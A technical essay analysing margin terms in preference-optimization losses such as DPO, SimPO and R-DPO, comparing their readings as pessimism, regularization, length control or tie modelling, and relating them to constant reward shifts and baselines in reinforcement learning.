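# Margin terms in preference-optimization losses: pessimism, regularization, length effects and optimism

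## Preference losses, margins and two meanings of caution

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model with comparisons between responses instead of examples to imitate. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge (a person, or another model standing in for one) preferred to the other. A typical training loss pushes the score of the preferred response, the winner, above the score of the loser. Since 2023 many variants of the loss have added a margin, so that the winner has to lead by a set amount. Some researchers justify the margin as caution about unreliable reward estimates, others as regularization or a way to record how strongly the judge preferred the winner, and some margins exist only to stop responses from growing longer. All of these margins enter the formula in the same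 place, so one can't tell from a better benchmark score which justification was right.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Most work connects the judge's choices to quality through the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the judge picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

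Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood. They then train the language model, or policy π, to maximize

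average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

The second step has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to get rid of the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective is

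π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What remains, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, is the implicit reward. Write y_w for the winner, y_l for the loser and d for the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) on a pair is then −log σ(d).

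Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight proportional to σ(−d). The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as d grows. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so d is zero and the weight is the same for every pair.

### Putting a margin into the loss

A margin m changes the loss to

−log σ(d − m).

A positive m is a right shift and a negative m a left shift, because subtracting m from d slides the graph of the loss against d sideways without changing its shape. The curve falls almost in a straight line on the left, then bends and flattens towards zero without reaching it. Under plain DPO, a pair with d = 0 has a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. With m = 1, the same pair has a loss of 1.31 and a weight of 0.73; with m = −1, it has a loss of 0.31 and a weight of 0.27. The "set amount" is a soft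 requirement, since a pair that has just reached d = m still has a loss of 0.69 and still contributes to the gradient.

The margin also has a probabilistic interpretation, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) work out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. If each response's reward carries random noise from a Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Then σ(d) is the probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's, and σ(d − m) is the probability that it does so by more than m. A judge who only picks the winner doesn't report how much better it was, so a right shift trains the policy on a stronger claim than the label contains and needs some further justification.

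Whether DPO has a margin depends on whether the reference term is part of the score. *AMaPO* (2025) scores a response by β log π alone, which gives DPO a margin of β(log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)) that varies by pair. This is algebraically correct, but if the reference term stays inside d, plain DPO has m = 0.

### What the margin depends on

The simplest margins are constants. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a hinge in place of the sigmoid:

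max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)).

The hinge really does stop pushing once the winner's log-probability leads by δ, which they set to 1. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, return to the sigmoid but drop the reference policy and score each response by its average log-probability per token:

d = (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x), with m = γ > 0,

where |y| is the number of tokens. In SimPO β no longer prices any KL divergence; it only scales the score. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, which works out to a required lead of roughly 0.2 to 0.75 in log-probability per token.

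Other margins follow the strength of the preference. The method of Amini and colleagues, ODPO, sets

m = α · f(score(x, y_w) − score(x, y_l)),

where f is an increasing function and the scores come from outside the policy, for instance from a sentiment classifier or from human quality ratings. Setting α to zero gives back DPO. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, also vary the margin by pair but use no outside score at training time. They raise it where the policy's own reward gap is already wide and lower it where the gap is narrow, on the view that narrow gaps mark ambiguous pairs.

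Length and uncertainty margins come out of a single piece of algebra. Suppose developers want the policy to maximize r(x, y) − c(x, y), where c is some cost they attach to a response. Repeating the DPO derivation, the implicit reward now stands for r − c. The judge's choices still reflect r alone, so the gap that explains them is d + c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l), and the margin is

m = c(x, y_l) − c(x, y_w).

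Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, charge α per token, which gives their method, R-DPO, the margin

m = α(|y_l| − |y_w|).

The term shifts the loss to the left and weakens its gradient when the winner is longer than the loser, and shifts it to the right when the winner is shorter. The paper equivalently writes the term with a plus sign and the lengths in reverse order. In the Anthropic dialogue data used for training, winners average 79.6 tokens and losers 75.7, so the average shift is slightly to the left.

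Charge for uncertainty instead, with u(x, y) measuring how poorly the data pin down a response's reward, and the margin becomes

m = u(x, y_l) − u(x, y_w).

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) arrive at this form in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, though their printed loss lacks the leading minus sign. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) print it correctly in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* and note as a weakness that the uncertainties of the two responses cancel when they are equal, however large they are. The margin need not be positive, and a winner more uncertain than the loser produces a left shift.

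Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, shift the sigmoid further left. Their "pessimistic" sigmoid adds a positive term λ to d, so m = −λ and every pair gets a left shift, with a larger shift for more uncertain pairs. They reason that the policy then needs a smaller reward gap to explain the same choice, so it ends up with more modest estimates of how much better the winner is. This result is awkward for the view that caution corresponds to a right shift.

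### Staying close and being pessimistic

"Conservative" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the policy stays close to the reference, with a small KL divergence from it. It can also mean pessimism, which is lowering a reward estimate where the data leave it uncertain. Xiong and colleagues describe a pessimistic estimate as one that lies below the true reward with high probability. In practice, they subtract an uncertainty term from the best-fitting reward.

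The two are easy to confuse because people often justify the KL penalty as a precaution. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, say it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. A small example, adapted from Barla and colleagues, shows the difference. A prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Both have an estimated reward of 1. Judges have compared A with other responses a thousand times and B only ten times, so suppose the standard error is 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B.

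The KL-regularized policy splits evenly between A and B for any value of β, because its objective depends only on the estimates, which are equal, and the reference, which gives both responses the same probability. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate gives A a score of 0.95 and B a score of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then picks A about 99% of the time, so pessimism moves the policy away from the reference. If the reference had instead favoured B nine to one, the KL penalty alone would have kept the policy at 90% on B, the response that almost nobody had checked, while the pessimistic policy would have put about 91% on A.

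Optimism adds one standard error instead of subtracting it. This gives A 1.05 and B 1.5, so the policy now picks B about 99% of the time. Picking B this often is a good way to find out how good B is if someone judges the result, but it serves the user poorly.

The example assumes that the data did not come from the reference, since a reference that gave A and B equal probability would have produced them about equally often. Such data is common. Barla and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of models including GPT-4. Distance from the reference is a poor measure of uncertainty for such data.

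Even when the reference did generate the data, the KL penalty is weak protection. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls it "insufficient to induce pessimism". For example, a policy that puts all its weight on a response to which the reference gave a one-in-a-million chance has a KL divergence of only about 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.4 units of reward, which a larger error in the reward estimate can outweigh. The paper introduces a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, and proves that this penalty does produce pessimism, provided the reference generated the data.

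A margin is distinct from both kinds of caution. The SLiC-HF loss has a margin δ in one term and a separately weighted cross-entropy term to keep the model near its starting point, so developers can change either without changing the other. SimPO has a margin but no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### Offline and online training

Whether pessimism or optimism makes sense depends on whether new labels will be collected to correct the reward estimates. In offline training the set of preference pairs is fixed, so if the data overstate a response's reward, no judge corrects the error. In online training the current policy writes new responses, a judge labels them, and training continues on the enlarged data. An overestimate then produces some bad samples, but it also adds labels where they were scarce. Xiong and colleagues therefore penalize uncertainty offline. Online, when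 the starting data are limited, they add a second policy that seeks out the responses whose rewards are most uncertain, within a limit on how far it may stray from the main policy. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024)
 combines optimism online and pessimism offline in one framework.

Researchers disagree about what separates online from offline training. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call a method online if the model generates new samples during training and learns from them, even if a reward model scores them. Xiong and colleagues reserve the word for training that can collect new human judgments as it proceeds, so they count reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model as offline. The stricter definition is more useful for questions about exploration, because scoring new responses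 with a fixed reward model adds no information about what people prefer.

Training is on-policy when the current policy writes the responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this setting with the ordinary DPO loss, drawing each new batch from the latest policy. For some SimPO experiments, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses per prompt and a ranking model pick the best and worst, once, before training began. These data resemble the policy's own output, but the training is offline because the dataset is fixed. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that even online preference methods can learn only from what the model produces. This limit is a reason to use optimism, since a policy that never writes a certain kind of response never gets a label for it.

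The formulas so far give little support to the natural conjecture that right shifts suit fixed datasets because they are cautious and left shifts suit online training because they explore. The pessimistic margin of Xiong and colleagues can take either sign, and so can the optimistic margin obtained by reversing it. Barla and colleagues also use a left shift for caution on fixed data. If a constant right shift is a form of pessimism, it must be for a reason other than this algebra.

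The reported successes don't show why margins help either, because the methods change several things at once. SimPO beats DPO on chat benchmarks, but it also averages over length and discards the reference policy. ODPO improves on DPO, but it uses outside scores that DPO doesn't. *ξ-DPO* (2026) finds that the effect of SimPO's γ depends on how the reward gaps are distributed in the dataset, so the same value may have different effects on different datasets. A margin might help through added information, regularization, length or pessimism, and each would lead to different experimental results. If the margin helps by adding information, shuffling the margins among the pairs should eliminate the gain, whereas a gain from regularization alone should remain. A gain that comes from length should shrink when the comparison holds length fixed, and one that comes from pessimism should be largest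 where the data are sparsest.

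## What a fixed margin does to the trained policy

The effects of a constant margin depend on how consistent the labels are. If judges disagree about a pair, a finite gap minimizes the loss, and the margin shifts that gap. If each pair has a single label that the policy can fit perfectly, no finite gap minimizes the loss, and the margin only changes how training proceeds.

### When judges disagree about a pair

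Suppose many judges compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and a fraction p of them prefer A. Let d be A's implicit reward minus B's. When B wins, the winner's lead is −d, so the average loss is

−p log σ(d − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − m).

Each vote for A pushes d up with weight σ(m − d), and each vote for B pushes it down with weight σ(m + d). The best-fitting gap is where the two pushes balance:

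p · σ(m − d) = (1 − p) · σ(m + d).

Writing z for e^d turns this into a quadratic equation,

(1 − p)z² − (2p − 1)e^m z − p = 0,

and d is the logarithm of its positive root. With no margin, the root is p/(1 − p), so d equals the log-odds that A wins.

The table gives the solution for p = 0.7, assuming that A and B are the only possible responses, that the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and that β = 1. Under these assumptions, the policy picks A with probability σ(d).

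| Margin m | Fitted gap d | Probability of A | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

Plain DPO reproduces the judges' 70–30 split. The right shift exaggerates the majority preference and more than doubles the KL divergence, while the left shift halves it. So if caution means staying close to the reference, a right shift is less cautious. Comparisons of margin methods should therefore report KL divergence alongside quality, as Amini and colleagues do for ODPO.

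For a large right shift, d is roughly m + log[(2p − 1)/(1 − p)], which grows without limit, so developers can make the policy as lopsided as they like. With a left shift, the loss behaves like e^(−d) as m becomes very negative, and the fitted gap approaches half the log-odds, so no left shift will bring the policy all the way back to the reference. For p = 0.7 the limit is 0.42, which still gives A a probability of 0.60.

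A right shift acts much like a weaker KL penalty. For the pair in the table, m = 1 with β = 1 gives the same policy as plain DPO with β = 0.59. The equivalent β depends on p, the share of judges who prefer A. If 55% prefer A, the margin raises the gap from 0.20 to 0.37, and the equivalent β is 0.54. If 90% prefer A, the gap rises from 2.20 to 3.10, and the equivalent β is 0.71. A constant margin therefore raises the gap by the largest proportion when judges are almost evenly split, which no single change of β can do.

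β also sets how much a given margin matters, because the margin is in units of reward while the policy's odds depend on d/β. Going from m = 0 to m = 1 in the table multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.8. With β = 0.1 the same step multiplies them by about 340, although plain DPO would already pick A more than 99.9% of the time.

At p = 0.5 the quadratic becomes z² = 1, so d is zero for every m, and evenly split pairs keep the policy at the reference's odds whatever the constant margin. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide some experimental support for the zero-margin case in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They had a translation model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied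 pair. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data kept the policy closer to the reference but somewhat reduced translation quality. The effect was weaker in a summarization task, where about one pair in eight was a tie, compared with half in translation.

Each of those tied pairs was still labeled with a winner, the translation with the slightly higher score. The 50–50 split therefore existed only as an average over many similar pairs, and a policy that could memorize every label would not have to match it.

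### When every pair has one label

Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair of responses and little overlap between pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports that 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts in its training version of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, had only one distinct pair of responses.

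If p = 1, nothing pushes d back down. The loss −log σ(d − m) keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, whatever the margin. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves what this means for the policy, under an assumption about the dataset. A policy minimizes the DPO loss exactly when the total probability of all losing responses goes to zero and every winner keeps some probability. The rest can go anywhere, including to responses that nobody has ever compared. β makes no difference to which policies qualify, even though its purpose was to price distance from the reference. Neither does m, because an infinite gap brings the loss to zero for any finite margin. (Losses with a finite target gap, such as a squared error, don't have this problem.)

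The margin still changes the gradient weight σ(m − d), which sets how hard a pair pushes at each step:

| Margin m | Weight at d = 0 | Weight at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A right shift of 1 raises the weight by about half at d = 0 and more than doubles it at d = 2. The factor approaches e, about 2.7, for pairs with a very wide gap. The right shift therefore moves some of the training effort to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. With a left shift, the weights of these pairs approach zero sooner, and the remaining effort goes mostly to pairs that the policy still gets wrong or barely gets right. In DPO, every pair starts at d = 0 because the policy and reference terms cancel. SimPO has no reference policy, so the starting gap depends on the model and differs by pair, which makes the weights unequal from the first step.

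A simplified calculation shows how long the effect lasts. Suppose a single gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to its weight. After 10 units of training time, it reaches 2.2 without a margin and 3.0 with m = 1. After 1,000 units, it reaches 6.9 and 7.9. The margin's contribution settles near 1 while the gap keeps growing like the logarithm of time, so the margin accounts for a shrinking share of the gap. Late in training, a run without the margin would reach the same gap if it trained about 2.7 times as long.

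With many pairs competing for the same parameters, it is less obvious that the margin only speeds things up. Classification theory settles one version of this question. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, studied classifiers trained on data in which some classes are rare. Leaving out a weighting factor, their loss for an example with label y (+1 or −1) and classifier score f is

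log(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δ·y·f)).

The offset ι is the margin m, and Δ multiplies the score much as β multiplies the log-ratio in DPO. Both ι and Δ can differ between classes. Preference learning fits this form if the two responses in each pair appear in random order and the label is +1 when the first response won.

Their main theorem covers linear classifiers on separable data, where some classifier gets every training label right. They minimize the loss under a cap on the size of the classifier's weights. As the cap grows, the direction of the weights, which determines all the predictions, approaches that of a support vector machine, the classifier that keeps the training examples as far from its decision boundary as possible. If the multiplier Δ differs between the classes, the boundary lies farther from one class than from the other. The offsets don't affect the limit, because adding a constant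 to large scores hardly matters, while multiplying them still does. A multiplier common to all examples has no effect on the limiting direction either, so neither a single β nor a single m for the whole dataset would change it.

Deep networks seem to behave similarly. Kini and colleagues trained two networks on a version of CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. One network used multipliers alone, and the other used multipliers and offsets. After 200 passes through the data, training accuracy was about 93% without the offsets and 97% with them, and the network with offsets also did better on a balanced test set. After 300 passes, the two networks' test accuracies were very close.

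That convergence can take longer than anyone trains. In the same paper's main comparison, which tuned each method, offsets alone beat multipliers alone on all four datasets, scoring 78.2% against 73.3% on one version of CIFAR-10. Preference training tends to be short. The main HelpSteer3 runs of Khorasani and colleagues, for example, stop after 150 updates. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO stays close to its starting model without any KL penalty, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate. A policy like that is far from the infinite gaps in the theory, so the margin's temporary effect may well matter more than its effect at convergence.

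The theorem weakens Meng and colleagues' argument for γ, which is that a larger target margin typically helps classifiers generalize. In the linear, separable case, training without a target margin already converges toward the classifier with the largest margin, and a constant γ doesn't change that limit. If γ improves generalization in language models, the reason is probably early stopping, the way a nonlinear network shares parameters between pairs, or conflicting labels, to which the calculation for split votes applies.

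### What a margin assumes about the judge

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the judge's choice. A loss with a margin can be read the same way only if σ(d − m) is the probability that A wins and σ(−d − m) is the probability that B wins. With m = 1 and two equally good responses, each probability is 0.27 and they sum to 0.54, so there would have to be some other outcome with probability 0.46.

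The obvious candidate is a tie. Rao and Kupper proposed a model in 1967 in which a judge can't perceive differences smaller than some threshold α and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below it. Chen and colleagues write its probabilities in DPO's terms. A wins with probability σ(d − α), and the two responses tie with probability

(e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α),

which is exactly what the two win probabilities leave over. A right shift is thus the win half of a tie model, with m as the threshold. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. On the same reading, SimPO's recommended γ of 0.5 to 1.5 describes a judge who calls equally scored responses a tie between 24% and 64% of the time.

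SimPO, however, does not train on ties, so its margin keeps the part of this model that widens gaps without the part that narrows them. A tied pair contributes a gradient weight of σ(α − d) − σ(α + d), which pulls the gap back towards zero. With α = log 3 and d = 2, a tie pulls the gap down with a weight of 0.67, while a win pushes it up with a weight of 0.29. When Chen and colleagues trained with the full model, adding tied pairs brought the policy closer to the reference without the loss of quality they had seen in plain DPO.

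This matters even if the judge has a threshold. Suppose the true gap and the threshold are both 1. A then wins 50% of the comparisons, B wins 12%, and 38% are ties. If the developers discard the ties, as is common, A wins 81% of the remaining comparisons. Plain DPO then fits a gap of 1.43, which is already too large. DPO with m = 1, matching the judge's threshold, fits a gap of 2.21. The margin that would be correct in a model that includes ties therefore makes the estimate worse once they are discarded. Khorasani and colleagues describe their own margin losses as surrogates and note that an exact likelihood would need to model the ties or how they were removed.

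A left shift has the opposite problem. With m = −1, two equally good responses each "win" with probability 0.73, and the total of 1.46 is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. One can still interpret σ(d + 1) as the probability that A is at most 1 worse than B, since each response can be at most 1 worse than the other. The policy then learns from a weaker claim than the label, whereas with a right shift it learns from a stronger one.

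Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, turn this asymmetry into a formal condition. They replace Bradley-Terry with a broader theory of choice in which judges may abstain. The probability of choosing A over B is F(u_A − u_B), where u is a response's utility and F is an increasing function with

F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1.

The probabilities of preferring each of the two responses can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. The sum can't exceed one, and σ(z − m) meets this condition only if m is zero or positive. SimPO's margin therefore satisfies it, while a negative m, which shifts the function left, does not.

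I take this to be a restriction on one interpretation of left shifts and not on their use.

Their main theorem allows any strictly increasing loss function to be paired with any of these choice models through a suitable scoring rule. A left-shifted logistic loss qualifies, as long as the shift is treated as part of the loss and not as a description of the judge. A right shift can meet the condition and still describe judges inaccurately. In the 70–30 example with m = 1, the fitted gap of 1.43 implies that judges choose A 61% of the time, choose B 8% and abstain 31%, although nobody in the example abstained.

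Several papers interpret the margin as a home advantage instead. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) describes the sports version of the model, in which a factor θ multiplies the strength of whichever side plays at home. This adds log θ to the home side's reward, and the two win probabilities still sum to one. Meng and colleagues mention the home advantage in a footnote. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) spells it out by treating the losing response as the home team, so the other response wins with probability 1/(1 + h·e^(−d)). This equals σ(d − log h), so m = log h.

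Home advantage in football is set before the match, but a fixed margin gives the advantage to whichever response lost the comparison. If the advantage belonged to one side beforehand, say because judges favour whichever response they read first, the best-fitting gap would be the log-odds minus a constant, and it would not exaggerate the majority the way a fixed margin does.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, also start from the home-advantage reading but reject it because adding a constant margin to DPO with its reference policy steadily lowered performance. They propose that γ in SimPO stands in for a hypothetical good reference policy that favours the winner over the loser by the same per-token ratio in every pair. This proposal has a similar difficulty, because such a policy would already have to rank every pair correctly, and it can't exist if two judges label the same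 pair differently.

The length and uncertainty margins derived earlier, by contrast, are home advantages in the strict sense. R-DPO's α(|y_l| − |y_w|) changes sign when the winner and loser are swapped, so the two win probabilities sum to one. The same is true of any margin that comes from assigning a penalty to each response. A constant margin keeps its sign under the swap, so no such penalty can produce it whichever response wins. An uncertainty penalty would give a constant margin m only if the loser were more uncertain than the winner by exactly m, regardless of which response the judge chose.

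## Constant shifts as caution or exploration in reinforcement learning

The best precedent for linking the sign of a shift to caution or exploration comes from reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) added the same constant to every reward. A positive constant made the agent stick to familiar actions, which helped when it trained on fixed data. A negative constant made it try new actions, which helped when it could collect its own data. If margins worked the same way, right shifts would suit offline preference training and left shifts would suit online training.

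### How a constant changes which actions look good

Sun and colleagues studied value-based methods, in which a network estimates the Q-value of each action in each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps later by 0.81, and so on. Adding 1 to every reward therefore raises every true Q-value by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, adding a constant b raises them by b divided by one minus the discount factor. Every action gains the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

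But the network's starting estimates don't move with the rewards, and they usually lie near zero. Suppose an agent has tried action A, whose true value is 5, and has never tried action B, whose true value is 7:

| Constant added to each reward | Learned value of A | Estimate for untried B | Action the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 15 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | A |
| −1 | −5 | 0 | B |

With the negative constant, the agent tries B, learns that its shifted value is −3, and keeps choosing it because −3 is higher than −5. With the positive constant, B looks far worse than it is, so the agent doesn't try it. The agent misses the better action here, but avoiding B is a sensible default offline, where the agent can't check whether B is any good. Subtracting the 10 from all the values shows that adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting every estimate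 at −10.

This equivalence was already known for agents that store a separate number for each state and action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves a more general version, in which the added reward depends on the state. In a neural network, however, an update to A also changes the estimate for B. A network that learned to output 15 everywhere would rate B as highly as A, and the caution would vanish. Sun and colleagues assume that estimates stay near zero for actions unlike any in the data. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, warn that a network with high starting values may not keep its estimates high for novel actions, so whether the mechanism works in a deep network has to be tested.

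### Positive and negative shifts in practice

For the offline case, Sun and colleagues trained two existing algorithms, BCQ and CQL, on fixed sets of 10,000 recorded steps from simulated robots. A positive shift improved learning in every experiment, and a negative shift made it worse. They usually added 8 to each reward, but 1 worked better on one dataset and 50 on another. Every positive constant they tried helped BCQ. CQL already lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions, and on one dataset the larger constants held it back, as one would expect if the agent had become too pessimistic. Sun and colleagues acknowledge having no theory for choosing the constant.

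For online learning, Sun and colleagues trained three Q-networks with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and picked one at random to guide each episode. This beat standard TD3 on all five simulated robots and beat three networks without shifts on most of them. The most persuasive result involves random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar situations. Adding this bonus to a value-based agent made exploration worse. Sun and colleagues explain that every situation is unfamiliar at first, so the bonus begins as a positive shift. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, the method worked much better.

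Their result on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, is harder to interpret. Subtracting 5 from each reward improved final performance by about 60%, while adding 5 lowered it. But good Humanoid agents earn about 5 per step, so the subtraction also brought the average reward close to zero. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, show that centering rewards around zero itself helps, because the network doesn't have to learn a large constant before it can learn the small differences between actions. In one of their examples, with a discount factor of 0.99, the values of three states all lie between 98 and 102. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also finds that centering removes the harm from a large common offset.

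A study of the OneMax problem offers a test in which centering and optimism make opposite predictions. In OneMax, a genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained an agent to choose the algorithm's population size at each iteration so that it would evaluate as few candidate strings as possible. The reward is the improvement in the best string minus the number of evaluations. It is negative on average, so a negative shift moves it further from zero, which should hurt if centering is what matters. The table shows evaluations per bit for the best policies they found (lower is better):

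| Training setup | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| +5 per step | 5.65 | 6.79 | 7.89 | 8.55 |
| −5 per step | 5.00 | 5.52 | 5.67 | 6.12 |
| No shift, no discounting | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Policy derived from theory | 5.45 | 5.83 | 6.17 | 6.28 |

Shifts of +1 and +3 did about as badly as +5, and none of the positive shifts produced a reliable policy above n = 50. Making the agent act at random more often, up to half the time, didn't solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the agent had explored too little and that the negative shift fixed this.

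Episode termination is another possible explanation. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant can change the best policy when episodes end, because an agent that finishes early collects the constant fewer times. A OneMax run ends when the algorithm finds the string. By Nguyen and colleagues' approximation, an iteration with the smallest population takes about two evaluations, so adding 5 gives the agent a net reward of about 3 per iteration for continuing to search, while subtracting 5 gives it a reason to finish quickly. The same problem affects the mazes of Sun and colleagues, which end at the goal. It may also affect some of their offline results, since episodes with the hopping and walking robots normally end when the robot falls, and a positive constant added at every step rewards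 staying upright.

The other explanation is the planning horizon. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, but good runs at n = 100 take about 150 steps. Removing the discount improved the unshifted agent about as much as subtracting 5 did, and slightly more at every size except n = 200. Shifting was still faster. At n = 100, an agent with an automatically chosen negative shift averaged 0.34 evaluations per bit above the baseline over training, compared with 0.99 for the undiscounted agent without a shift. Exploration probably explains some of the benefit, but the OneMax results don't show how much.

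### Baselines when an older policy wrote the responses

Constants also matter in some recent methods for training language models to reason. Policy-gradient methods weight each response by its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. When the responses come from the current policy, adding a constant to the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a constant does change what a model learns when the responses come from an older copy of the policy, π_old.

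They analyse a squared-error loss that pulls β log(π/π_old) towards the advantage A. Because the probabilities have to sum to one, the policy generally can't match every advantage. The solution instead satisfies

log ρ + τρ = A/β, where ρ = π/π_old,

and τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. If τ is zero, the result is the usual KL-regularized policy. A positive τ holds back the responses with the highest advantages, and Sakhi and colleagues call this the pessimistic regime. A negative τ pushes those responses up further than the KL-regularized policy would, and small errors in the advantages can then cause large changes in the policy.

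τ is positive when the average of exp(A/β) over the old policy's responses is above one and negative when that average is below one. Raising every advantage by c multiplies the average by e^(c/β), so when β is 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the baseline changes it by a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose the old policy wrote two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The new policy picks the better response 73% of the time with a baseline of 0, and 83% of the time with a baseline of 0.5, the average reward. A baseline of about 0.72 gives 88%, the same as the KL-regularized policy. A baseline of 0.8 gives 90% and makes τ negative.

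OAPL, an existing method that uses this loss, estimates the KL-regularized baseline from a small group of responses. Sakhi and colleagues prove that this estimate puts the target in the unstable regime, except in degenerate cases. They instead subtract the group's average reward and then add β to every advantage. Adding β to the raw rewards would have no effect, because the average would also rise by β. They tested both methods by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. When the answers came from a policy 32 updates old, their version remained stable for β of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL collapsed at small values. Their version also did better with answers 128 and 256 updates old.

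The comparison is somewhat unfair to OAPL because the tested version used the same β for both computing advantages and regularization. In practice, OAPL uses a larger β for advantages, which moves it towards the pessimistic regime according to Sakhi and colleagues' own analysis.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) explains why a constant can have this effect. Adding δ to every advantage adds δ times the gradient of ordinary imitation learning on all the recorded responses, good and bad. This moves probability towards responses in the data and away from those that aren't. Cao and colleagues prove that, with this term, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Without it, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the model could learn. The δ in their theorem shrinks as the data grow, halving when the number of prompts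 quadruples. SimPO's γ doesn't depend on the amount of data.

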